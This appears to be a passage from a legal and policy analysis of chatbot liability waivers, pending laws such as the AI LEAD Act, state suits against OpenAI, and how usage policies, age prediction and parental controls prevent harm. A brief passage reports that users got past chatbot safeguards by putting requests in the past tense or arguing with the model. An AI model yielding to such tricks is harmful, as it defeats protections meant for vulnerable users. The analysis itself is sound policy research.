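Under Article 13, however, the maker still owes the victim full compensation if a defective product and a third party's conduct together cause an injury. In the Florida trial over a Tesla crash, the driver's share of the blame reduced the compensation Tesla owed, which the directive would not allow. A stranger attacked by a chatbot user would therefore be better protected in Europe if she could prove that the chatbot was defective and helped cause the attack.

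The directive also makes defects easier to prove. If a company fails to disclose evidence as required, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. Makers can still escape liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge available would not have revealed the defect. A better later version also does not by itself prove that the old one was defective, an argument OpenAI could make about the models that replaced GPT-4o.

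None of this applies to chatbots yet. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) brought the start of the new rules forward by one day, to 9 December 2026. Products already on sale by then stay under the old rules, but an update that substantially modifies a product counts as a new release, so frequently updated chatbots may not stay under them for long.

Member states must also write the directive into national law by 9 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm update, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by late summer. Twelve states had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. People generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so an injured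 user in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the old law until parliament passes the new one.

### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would restrict waivers nationwide. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it as S. 2937 on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. It does not appear to have advanced since. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

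Section 201 would ban, and make unenforceable, any language in an AI system's terms and conditions that "waives any right, proscribes any forum or procedure, or unreasonably limits liability" for harm the system causes. The word "unreasonably" would still allow some limits, although a company would struggle to defend $100 as a reasonable limit for a death.

Section 201's words about a forum could matter more. States have little power to ban arbitration clauses, because the Federal Arbitration Act overrides state laws that single them out. Congress can ban them, as it did in 2022 for claims of sexual assault and harassment. A clause that sends every claim to arbitration rules out the courts, so it seems to fall under section 201's ban. But the Supreme Court expects Congress to be clear when it intends to ban arbitration clauses, and section 201 does not mention arbitration. A company would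 argue that the wording is too vague to override the Federal Arbitration Act.

Section 301 would also let people sue a company for putting a banned clause in its terms. This would help because unenforceable clauses still influence people who don't know the law. In experiments published in 2019 by the legal scholar Meirav Furth-Matzkin, tenants were much more likely to pay costs that were legally the landlord's if their lease said tenants had to pay them. A bereaved parent who reads a $100 liability cap may likewise never call a lawyer.

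Under Section 101, a claimant could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken express promise about the product. The claimant could also sue for strict liability if the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". Because this wording covers foreseeable misuse, a developer could not defeat a strict liability claim by showing only that the user broke a rule. Strict liability would apply even if the developer had taken all possible care and had no contract with the claimant.

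The protection for users under 18 is narrower. A developer does not have to warn about a risk that is open and obvious to the user, and the bill presumes that no risk is open and obvious to a minor. This presumption would help a family claiming that ChatGPT lacked adequate warnings. It would not directly affect a claim about the design, or the share of blame a jury assigns to a teenager who deliberately evaded a safeguard.

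Section 102 of the AI LEAD bill would make some users liable. The bill counts anyone who uses or operates an AI system as a "deployer", even if they use it only for themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, states that a deployer "shall be treated as a developer" if they intentionally misuse a system contrary to its intended use. The misuse must also be a proximate cause of the harm, meaning it is connected closely enough to the harm for the law to count it as a cause. Under these conditions, a man who used a chatbot to plan an attack would owe his victim damages as if he had built the model.

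The bill would give usage policies a legal role that they now lack. A use intended by the developer could not count as misuse. If the developer had not specified an intended use, the court would infer one from the product's market and how the developer distributes it. Developers would therefore have a reason to describe intended uses narrowly, so that more of what users do counts as misuse.

But a narrow policy would not free the developer from liability. The user's misuse would have to be intentional, and a developer whose defective product also contributed would remain liable for its share of the harm. Section 102 also fits poorly when the user is the person harmed, because it concerns what a deployer owes to a claimant. The bill has no rule on reducing damages for the claimant's own fault, so courts would have to decide whether state comparative-fault rules still apply.

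If Congress passed the bill, it would apply to every lawsuit filed afterwards, including those over earlier injuries. Claimants would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. That period would not run while a claimant was under 18 or unable to understand their legal rights because of mental illness.

### State laws and a model bill

California has two relevant statutes, both in force since 1 January 2026. AB 316 bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that the user was at fault, because AB 316 expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's comparative fault.

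SB 243 applies to companion chatbots, which it defines broadly as systems that respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Character.AI plainly fits this definition, and ChatGPT arguably does. A company may not run such a chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and referring at-risk users to crisis services. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI and remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. This protection is weaker for a child who has claimed to be an adult, because the company may not know that the user is a minor.

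A person injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Section 1668 of California's Civil Code already invalidates clauses that excuse violations of law, so the statute does not need its own ban on waivers. A chatbot's terms should therefore be unable to cap the damages, though they might still require arbitration. SB 243 will be of little direct use in most of the coordinated ChatGPT cases because the deaths and breakdowns occurred before it took effect.

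No state appears to have passed a law that expressly voids liability waivers in chatbot terms. A 2025 New York Senate bill, S5668, would have prevented a chatbot's owner from disclaiming liability for some harmful output merely by telling users that they were talking to a machine, but it does not appear to have become law.

The *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), by Winters, Williams and Bouffard, is a model bill for state legislatures from three consumer, privacy and child-advocacy groups. It would declare chatbots to be products and make a provider liable for any injury its chatbot causes a user, even if the provider took all reasonable care. It contains no clause that voids waivers. Under the bill, accepting general terms of use is not "affirmative consent", but that definition governs only what companies may do with personal data. The bill also leaves existing defences in place, so a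 company could still argue that the user had released it from liability. However, courts generally refuse to let disclaimers defeat claims over defective products, so declaring chatbots to be products would achieve much of what a ban on waivers would.

### Advertising safety and disclaiming it

Consumer-protection law lets a government act without challenging a waiver. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and every state has a similar statute. Florida's statute treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. It covers services as well as goods, so a claim under it does not depend on whether a chatbot is a product.

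The terms do not bind the government, which never accepted them. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), a restaurant worker had agreed to arbitrate any dispute with his employer, but the US Supreme Court let a federal agency sue for damages on his behalf because the agency had not signed the agreement. A state attorney general can make the same argument about a chatbot's arbitration clause.

A company could face a deception claim if its advertising promises more than its terms do. For example, it might tell parents that its chatbot is safe for teenagers but state in its terms that the service is supplied "as is" and that people use the output at their own risk. Parents see the advertisement and few open the terms, so they believe a claim that the company was unwilling to guarantee. The disclaimer may then hurt the company, because it suggests that the company knew its advertising was too confident.

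The weak point in that inference is that a clause about who pays for an accident is not a statement about how likely the accident is. A ski resort can honestly advertise well-trained staff and still ask skiers to sign a release from liability. To prove deception, a government needs evidence that the advertisement itself was likely to mislead, such as test results or internal warnings that contradict it. The disclaimer would support that evidence but is unlikely to be enough on its own.

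The Federal Trade Commission has already won an order on evidence of that kind. It accused DoNotPay, which sold what it called a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000 in a settlement the agency finalized in 2025. A claim about psychological safety will be harder to test than one about the quality of a legal service.

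### Florida, eight other states and the Federal Trade Commission

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. The state's *Complaint* has ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and asks for up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of the consumer-protection statute. It quotes OpenAI's message that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" and alleges that the company knew or should have known this was untrue. It also says OpenAI's advertisements do not disclose that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

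Florida does not contrast those advertisements with the "sole risk" clause or the liability cap. It does, however, allege in one count that OpenAI acted unconscionably by offering consumers, including children, take-it-or-leave-it terms that give no reasonable opportunity to understand how the product works. The legal test quoted in that count also requires contract terms that unreasonably favour one side. Florida identifies none, although the liability cap would have been an obvious candidate, and instead cites misleading safety claims and missing safeguards.

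Florida also alleges that when people chat without an account, OpenAI starts collecting their data as soon as they type, before they or their parents have seen any terms. If that is right, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that these users agreed to anything.

A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida then asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). The state wants a ban on offering ChatGPT to minors and on developing models without guardrails from a third party, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. No ruling on the request appears to have been reported as of early December 2026.

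On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately in their own courts. They mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. Bernard and Hendrix note that the states also treat the age ratings OpenAI gave its app, 12+ and 13+, as part of a false appearance of safety. Companies normally cite a minimum age in their defence, but the states treat it as a promise that the product suits anyone old enough to meet it.

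*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that OpenAI cited its minimum age and parental-permission rule in reply. OpenAI added that its teen version has safeguards against self-harm and sexual content, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. This average is little guide to the experience of the heaviest users, whom most of these lawsuits describe.

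More states may follow Florida in suing OpenAI. On 12 June, New York's attorney general served the company with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, reports that the subpoena demands records about advertising, methods of keeping users engaged, and the treatment of minors and older people. The Associated Press's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) quotes OpenAI's response that it has "built age prediction" and released tools for parents. Florida's suit, filed eleven days before the subpoena, alleges that the free version of ChatGPT has no age verification. Both statements could be accurate, because software that estimates a user's age does not verify it.

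In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character Technologies, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they enforce their own terms and age limits. For this inquiry, it used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer-protection law. The agency does not appear to have charged either company.

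No court has found that OpenAI deceived consumers about safety, and the nine states' suits are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because their allegations are not fully independent. Florida's suit takes much of its account of Adam Raine's death from his parents' complaint, and it takes other passages from press reports. The eight October complaints share outside lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found that they also share long identical passages.

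These suits can still change products before any judgment. Levy notes that Meta agreed in August to stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. A similar settlement would protect chatbot users regardless of the terms they accepted when they signed up.

### The case against banning waivers

If companies cannot limit their liability, they have to cover the cost in some other way, such as charging more, offering less for free, or no longer serving the people most likely to be hurt. The legal economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that liability may not be worth its cost for widely sold products, because regulation and the fear of losing customers already push makers towards safety. They estimated that for every dollar a victim receives, about another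 dollar goes to legal and administrative expenses.

The argument is weaker for chatbots than for many other products. Customers punish a maker only if they can see the danger, and chatbot harm happens in private conversations that the company holds. Regulation is also new. But the point about legal costs is sound, and under a ban much of the money would likely go to lawyers and experts.

People who warn that liability can hold back innovation usually cite American makers of light aircraft. Deliveries fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to fewer than 1,000 in 1994, and the makers blamed lawsuits over planes that were decades old. Cessna stopped making small piston-engined aircraft in 1986 and resumed after Congress barred most claims over planes more than 18 years old. Fuel prices and a glut of used aircraft also contributed to the collapse. A chatbot's maker can limit its liability more easily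 than an aircraft maker, because it can change or withdraw an old model at any time.

Small developers have a better case for relief than OpenAI does, since one verdict could bankrupt them. The European Union's directive makes some allowance for this by exempting free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. It also lets a larger manufacturer agree not to seek repayment from a small software company whose component causes harm. Such an agreement does not reduce the injured person's claim against either company.

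A more serious concern is that heavy liability could limit access to chatbots. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a similar concern in October 2025 when he vetoed AB 1064, which did not concern waivers but would have restricted companion chatbots for children. He said he feared that it could unintentionally keep minors from using such tools at all. A company facing a large verdict for every conversation that goes wrong might likewise stop its chatbot from discussing suicide with anyone. Lawmakers could make this less likely by protecting companies that follow a recognised clinical standard. The AI LEAD Act does not go that far, since a court may consider compliance with safety rules but compliance does not rule out liability.

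British gyms and riding schools have operated for decades without being able to waive liability for negligent injury, which suggests that banning such waivers need not destroy the businesses affected. But British claims are much cheaper. Judges rather than juries normally set the damages, the loser usually pays most of the winner's legal costs, and the statutory payment for bereavement in England and Wales has been £15,120 since 2020. An American company that lost its waiver could face a verdict hundreds of times larger, so the British record offers only modest reassurance about costs in the United States.

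A ban on waivers would not oblige courts to compensate users who act in bad faith. Suppose a healthy adult spends an evening tricking a chatbot into explaining how to make a dangerous drug, takes it, and sues. It seems unfair to charge other subscribers for his injury. Comparative fault could reduce his damages in California, and a European court could refuse them entirely under Article 13. English courts also refuse to compensate people for the consequences of their own serious crimes, even when a defendant's negligence led to them. In *Gray v Thames Trains* (2009), a negligently caused rail crash left a man with a psychiatric illness, and he killed a stranger while suffering from it. The House of Lords held that he could not recover damages for his detention or the earnings he lost because of it.

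A valid waiver lets the company win early by producing the contract. Without one, the company can still win, but it has to prove what the user knew and intended, which may require the full transcripts, expert witnesses and a trial. Honest users would pay part of the legal costs through higher prices, but a valid waiver would also defeat their own claims if the company's carelessness injured them.

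## How far usage policies prevent harm

A usage policy prevents harm only if it changes how users behave or the company steps in when they break the rules, whatever the policy's effect in court. To change their behaviour, users have to know the rules, be able to follow them and have a reason to do so. If they break the rules, the company has to detect the violation and stop the harm.

These chances multiply, so a few low ones can make a rule nearly useless. Suppose, for example, that 90 per cent of the businesses using a model know a rule, 90 per cent of those can obey it, and 90 per cent of those have a good enough reason to. About 73 per cent of the businesses then comply. If the company detects half of the remaining violations and stops 80 per cent of those it detects, the rule and its enforcement together prevent about 84 per cent of the harm.

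Now suppose only 5 per cent of people in a suicidal crisis know the rule, half of those can obey it, and a fifth of those have a reason to, so that one person in 200 complies. With the same rates of detection and intervention, about 40 per cent of the harm is prevented, nearly all of it by the company's monitoring.

| | Business operator | Malicious user | Child | Person in suicidal crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
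| Knowledge | Usually has staff who read the contract | Knows the act is wrong | Rarely reads the rules | Rarely reads the rules |
| Ability to obey | Good, except for faults inside the model | Full | Limited by age and judgement | Limited by the crisis itself |
| Reason to obey | Could lose its product | Only fear of being caught | Weak | Very weak |
| Detection | Audits and monitoring | Monitoring, which users try to evade | Depends on spotting a child's account | Often possible, because messages reveal the danger |
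| Stopping the harm | Developer can cut off access | User can open a new account or switch models | Safer settings, or an alert to a parent | Closing the account leaves the crisis in place |

### Duties that users cannot carry out

Klyman argued that developers use usage policies to shift responsibility for risky uses onto users, who are often the wrong people to bear it. Companies that buy access to a model will probably comply because they fear legal trouble, but the average individual is unlikely to change their behaviour much because of a policy. In Klyman's clearest example, it may be workable to hold someone responsible for maliciously spreading self-harm content, but not to hold a vulnerable person responsible for asking a chatbot for help with harming themselves.

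Klyman also pointed out that most users have no interest in producing forbidden content and may follow a policy even if nobody enforces it. But most of them would have behaved the same way without the policy, so their compliance is weak evidence that it works.

Even a conscientious user would struggle to keep track of the rules. Hardly anyone reads the terms of one service, and many people use several models in a day, perhaps through a phone's assistant, a search engine and a chatbot. Each may have different rules, which Klyman expected to cause accidental misuse. Users can also get past a safeguard by accident. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) noted that people had done so by putting a request in the past tense or by arguing with the model. Newer models may resist these particular methods.

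The threat of losing an account is a very weak deterrent for a person planning suicide. It could even do harm if the person disguises a question to avoid a ban and so hides the warning signs that the company's software is meant to detect.

### What companies disclose about enforcement

If users can't be relied on to follow the rules, prevention depends on enforcement, and in 2024 outsiders knew little about it. Klyman cited transparency reports covering 14 developers. Ten disclosed some general information about enforcement, eight whether users could appeal, and seven whether they gave users a reason for enforcement action. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its policy for generative AI. Klyman concluded that there was no clear evidence that the policies limited dangerous uses, and suspected that some companies published them as public relations, since an unenforced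 policy requires nothing of them.

Anthropic now publishes the number of accounts it bans. It reported 1.1 million for the second half of 2024 (*Platform Security*, 2025), 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025), 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (January 2026 edition) and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (July 2026 edition).

The last increase in bans was nearly eightfold, but it doesn't show that harmful use, or Anthropic's ability to catch it, grew by that much. In 2025 Anthropic described the bans as a response to violations of its usage policy. The 2026 editions add violations of its terms of service and of its rules on where people may use Claude. The total therefore includes people who logged in from unsupported countries as well as fraudsters, and Anthropic doesn't break the headline figure down by reason.

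Appeals give a rough indication of how often bans are mistaken. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11 per cent of those appealed, up from about 4 per cent in late 2024. But there were only 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans, and some people whom Anthropic wrongly banned may have switched to another chatbot instead of appealing.

OpenAI discloses less about bans. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives figures for government data requests and reports of child abuse material, but not for banned accounts. The company also files figures under the European Union's Digital Services Act. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that these figures cover only users in the Union, count a warning as a suspension, and can count several actions over one piece of content. Readers therefore can't use the number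 of suspensions to work out how many people lost access.

None of these totals includes the violations the companies missed. Violations of some rules are also much easier to detect than violations of others. Of the 15,079 reports Anthropic made to the American clearing house for child abuse material in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from matching uploaded files against digital fingerprints of known images. No such fingerprint exists for a conversation that slowly deepens a delusion. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that a message can look harmless until somebody sees the pattern across a long conversation or several conversations.

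Enforcement also has drawbacks for other people, since it requires companies to monitor private conversations. Klyman added that strict policies can block useful work, such as advice that helps drug users avoid an overdose, and can deter researchers who need to provoke bad behaviour to study it.

### Banned users who come back

Malicious users know that what they're doing is wrong, so preventing harm depends on catching and stopping them. OpenAI's software flags suspicious accounts, and trained staff review the conversations in context. If they find a serious violation, the company closes the account, bans the person's other accounts and tries to block new ones. It tells the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others.

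This process does catch people. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned accounts linked to romance scammers, Chinese law enforcement and a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. Several of these users had also been using tools other than ChatGPT, so a ban would have made their work harder but not necessarily ended it.

Banning a user's account may not keep them off a service. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in western Canada. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI's systems had detected her account in June 2025 and that the company banned it without telling the police. OpenAI confirmed the ban in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. In the same letter, it disclosed that she had a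 second account, which it found only after the police named her, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

OpenAI had spotted a dangerous user and enforced its policy, but she could still use ChatGPT through a second account. This does not prove that ChatGPT helped her plan the attack, or that calling the police would have prevented it.

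OpenAI has since relied more on measures that don't need the user's cooperation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that the company says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI gave no breakdown, so the number that involved a real threat is unknown. It also announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. Users therefore can't get more detail by lying about their purpose, but historians and journalists with legitimate reasons for asking also get less.

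In the San Francisco stalking case, the alleged failure came during human review. According to Bloomberg Government, the woman alleges in her complaint that OpenAI's software deactivated her former boyfriend's account in August 2025 under the label "Mass Casualty Weapons", and that a member of the safety team reviewed it the next day and restored it, although the chats allegedly named people he was targeting. She also says that OpenAI did nothing when she reported him. OpenAI says it suspended him on 8 April 2026, when it first learned of the situation.

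She sued a day later. On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until 6 May, when the court would consider a longer order. OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order mainly prevented the company from restoring it again.

The usage policy prohibited the man from threatening her, but she could not enforce it. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) invites outsiders to report violations, but the company decides how to respond. She had to persuade a judge to require a three-week lock on the man's account, and even then he could still use another company's chatbot.

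### Age prediction

A minimum age is of little use if children can enter a false date of birth. In *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026), OpenAI announced software that partly addresses this problem by estimating whether a user is under 18 from signals such as conversation topics, the time of day and the age of the account. If the user is probably a minor according to the estimate, the account moves to ChatGPT for Teens, a set of extra safeguards and settings that OpenAI launched under that name on 18 August. An adult wrongly classified as a minor can have these restrictions removed by giving an outside company a live selfie or an identity document.

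This approach doesn't require the child to know or obey the rule, so its value depends on how often the software is wrong. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page updated in November 2026, describes the system as "not perfect" but gives no error rate.

*OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* (The Decoder) reported in March that OpenAI's age-prediction system misclassified minors as adults in roughly 12 per cent of cases, and that about 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week. If that rate applied to all of them, about 12 million minors would get the adult version. OpenAI may have improved the system since.

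Setting the age-detection software to classify more users as minors would catch more minors but also misjudge more adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in teen mode who object to giving up privacy to prove their age. ChatGPT has roughly a billion weekly users, of whom perhaps 900 million are adults, so each percentage point of error puts about nine million adults in teen mode.

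The child-advocacy group Common Sense Media published the most detailed outside test, Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, on 7 October 2026. It draws on more than 4,000 prompts sent before and after the August launch. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, gives further details of the same tests. Over a week, the testers used accounts registered to adults to send about 1,000 prompts mentioning things like puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. No account switched to teen mode, even after the testers repeatedly wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT's replies reflected the age they gave.

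The week of scripted messages shows that a child may spend at least several days in the adult version, even after stating their age. It can't establish how often the software misses real teenagers, whose accounts have a longer history.

### Parental controls

Parental controls involve an adult who may be better able to protect the child, but the parent has to set them up and the child has to agree. Either one can invite the other to link accounts, according to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls*. The teenager can disconnect later, though the parent is told, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens*. Parents can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable but can't read the conversations. According to OpenAI's *Nouveau : contrôles parentaux*, they may get an alert if OpenAI detects acute distress and, since July 2026, if it bans the teenager for violent activity.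 A teenager who is hiding a crisis from a parent therefore has a reason to refuse the invitation.

In the Institute's tests, testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen newly linked accounts without triggering an alert, even after conversations of up to an hour. The wider testing produced four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI later disclosed that alerts can take several hours to start working after accounts are linked, but Fowler says they also failed well after that. If alerts depend on a history of such conversations, they are most likely to miss a teenager who mentions suicide for the first time.

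ChatGPT's help within the conversation was mixed. When the Institute's clinical reviewers thought a crisis resource was warranted, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33 per cent of responses before teen mode launched and 23 per cent afterwards. Referrals to a specific professional fell from 68 to 58 per cent, though it more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. It also reliably refused sexual roleplay. The comparison can't separate the effect of teen mode from the effects of other changes OpenAI made that summer. The Institute takes money from industry, including some of the companies it evaluates, but says it has full editorial independence.

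### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply

Sometimes either the user or the developer could prevent a harm. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should aim to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. It can do this by placing the loss on whichever party can avoid the accident most cheaply, because that party will then take every precaution that costs less than the injuries it prevents.

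It matters whether the law makes a chatbot company or its users bear a loss, because the company can't bargain separately with a billion users. If they could bargain at no cost, the law's choice would matter much less, since whoever bore the loss could pay the other side to take the cheaper precaution.

Suppose a chatbot with a million users contributes to ten serious injuries a year among people in crisis, and each injury represents a loss of $5 million. As a precaution, every user could spend two hours a year learning the rules and checking risky answers. All of them would have to do it, because nobody knows in advance who will fall into a crisis. If their time is worth $20 an hour, this would cost $40 million. It would prevent only two injuries, because people in crisis are the least likely to follow through. The developer could instead spend $6 million on better detection and trained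 staff, which would prevent five injuries.

| | Users take precautions | Developer takes precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $40 million | $6 million |
| Injuries prevented | 2 | 5 |
| Cost per injury prevented | $20 million | $1.2 million |
| Value of injuries prevented, minus cost | −$30 million | +$19 million |

The figures are invented, and they leave out the cost of false alarms. If the developer's system wrongly interrupts 100,000 conversations and each interruption costs the user $50 in time and annoyance, the net benefit falls to $14 million. If false alarms cost users more than $19 million in total, the precaution would no longer be worth taking, even though the developer would still be the cheaper avoider.

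The user is better placed to prevent harm when she knows something the developer doesn't. Suppose a shopkeeper asks a chatbot to work out a tax deduction, and there is a 2 per cent chance of an error that would cost her $2,000. The expected loss is $40. Checking the result against her own records would take ten minutes of her time, worth $10, and catch nine errors in ten, saving her $36 on average. The developer doesn't have her records and can't tell which answers she will act on. Paying an accountant to review every answer would cost far more than $40 each time. A rule requiring her to check the output therefore gives the duty to the right person, especially if the chatbot reminds her when she asks.

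Making a malicious user bear the loss prevents an attack only if the prospect deters him, and someone who expects to die or go to prison won't care about a damages claim. Yet he looks like the cheapest avoider, because he can avoid the harm at no cost by not attacking anyone. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff (1972) later changed the test to ask who is best placed to compare the costs and act on the answer. Under that version, a developer may still need to take precautions against an attacker who is entirely to blame.

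Information also matters under the reframed test. The developer is usually better placed to make the comparison because it can observe failures across millions of conversations, while a user sees only their own. But regulators and courts can't check that comparison unless the developer discloses how often its safeguards fail.

### Why operators can take on more

Operators are the best candidates for safety duties. They usually have someone who reads the contract, and they lose their product if the developer cuts off their access. Larger operators can negotiate a lower price or better tools in return for taking on a duty. There are also far fewer operators than users, so a developer can practically audit them.

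Operators often know their users better than the developer does. A company that sells a homework app to schools knows from the class list that its users are 12. The developer may see only anonymous text from the app, so it would have to guess their ages with the kind of software described above. The operator can apply the right settings with little effort.

An operator can't repair the model itself. If the model tends to give dangerous answers late in long conversations, the developer can correct this once for everybody. Suppose the correction costs $1 million, and 100 operators would each have to spend $50,000 on a filter to achieve the same result. The operators would spend $5 million in total, so the duty belongs with the developer. Research cited by Henderson and Lemley found that operators can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards when they customise it. A sensible contract would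 require the developer to warn of this risk and the operator to test the customised model.

Shifting a duty to an operator is also pointless if nobody checks that it performs the duty. OpenAI no longer approves applications in advance, so it depends on monitoring to find operators that ignore its rules. An operator may be a one-person business that accepted the terms as casually as any consumer.

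Usage policies are harder to enforce when a cloud company distributes models from several developers. In 2024 Amazon's cloud service offered models from seven developers, including Amazon itself. Klyman found that Anthropic's list of prohibited uses matched each of the other six developers' lists on fewer than 60 per cent of categories. Amazon would have needed different enforcement for different models, but Klyman found little evidence that distributors had set this up.

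### Models that anyone can download

Some developers let people download a model's *weights*, the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Users can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't see their conversations or close their accounts. Of the 30 developers Klyman studied, 12 released their main models this way. On average, they banned slightly more uses than the others (24.5 compared with 20). Klyman suggested that one possible reason is that a long list of bans has fewer drawbacks for a developer that can't enforce it anyway.

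Usage policies also have a weak legal basis. An open-source software licence normally relies on copyright. The owner permits copying on certain conditions, and anyone who breaks them loses that permission and infringes the copyright. Henderson and Lemley argue that model weights probably don't qualify for copyright, so developers may have no such permission to withdraw. They could still rely on contract law, but someone who gets a copy of the model from a friend has made no agreement with the developer.

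Even a claim against the original downloader is uncertain. Federal copyright law can override state contract claims that restrict copying material copyright doesn't protect, though courts disagree about how far this goes. Henderson and Lemley think that narrow bans on harmful uses are less likely to be overridden than bans on building a competing model. They also doubt that tricking a model into answering counts as hacking, because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people with lawful access to a computer do not break the federal hacking statute just by using it for a forbidden purpose.

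By the end of 2024, no developer had gone to court seeking damages or an injunction to enforce its usage policy. People had used openly available image generators to make sexual images of real people without their consent, even though the licences appeared to forbid it. San Francisco's city attorney, rather than the developers, sued the owners of websites offering this. Companies that host their own models have better options. They can delete an account without proving anything to a judge, and they have stronger legal claims against people who gain unauthorised access. Microsoft, for example, sued in December 2024 over the use of stolen customer credentials to get into its AI services.

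Henderson and Lemley recommend that legislatures ban harmful uses directly, because a statute binds everyone and comes from a public process. They acknowledge that a private licence could forbid some hateful or false speech that the First Amendment prevents a legislature from banning.

Licence terms can still influence careful users. A company may obey a legally doubtful term to avoid an expensive lawsuit, but a safety researcher may obey it too. Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 model forbade users to circumvent safety measures and made no exception for good-faith research. A term like that can discourage people who would find and report weaknesses, without stopping those who want to exploit them.

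## Model specifications as safeguards and as evidence

A usage policy prohibits users from asking for suicide methods, whereas a model specification requires nothing of users and directs the developer's own staff to build a model that won't supply those methods. The specification can therefore protect someone in crisis who has read neither document, provided that the model behaves as its developer intended. The obligation is internal, so the developer can rewrite the specification whenever it likes.

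### From written rule to deployed model

Developers have to train a model to follow its specification. The first published version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), dated 8 May 2024, describes one way of doing this. Researchers and data labellers use the text as guidelines when they create training data, for example by writing or comparing sample answers. The model is then trained to give answers like the ones they preferred, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Anthropic uses its constitution more directly, to generate synthetic training data and to rank the model's responses, according to Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*. Outsiders know few of the details. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, reports the complaint that the constitution gives little context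 on how it is used in training.

The developer then tests the model and releases it as part of a product, which adds memory, monitoring software and background instructions that the user usually can't see.

A model's behaviour can differ from its specification at any of these stages. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons. Training may lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach something the rule forbids, and no training covers every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. For example, it might learn to recommend a crisis line when it sees the word "suicide", and then miss a user who writes about giving away everything he owns.

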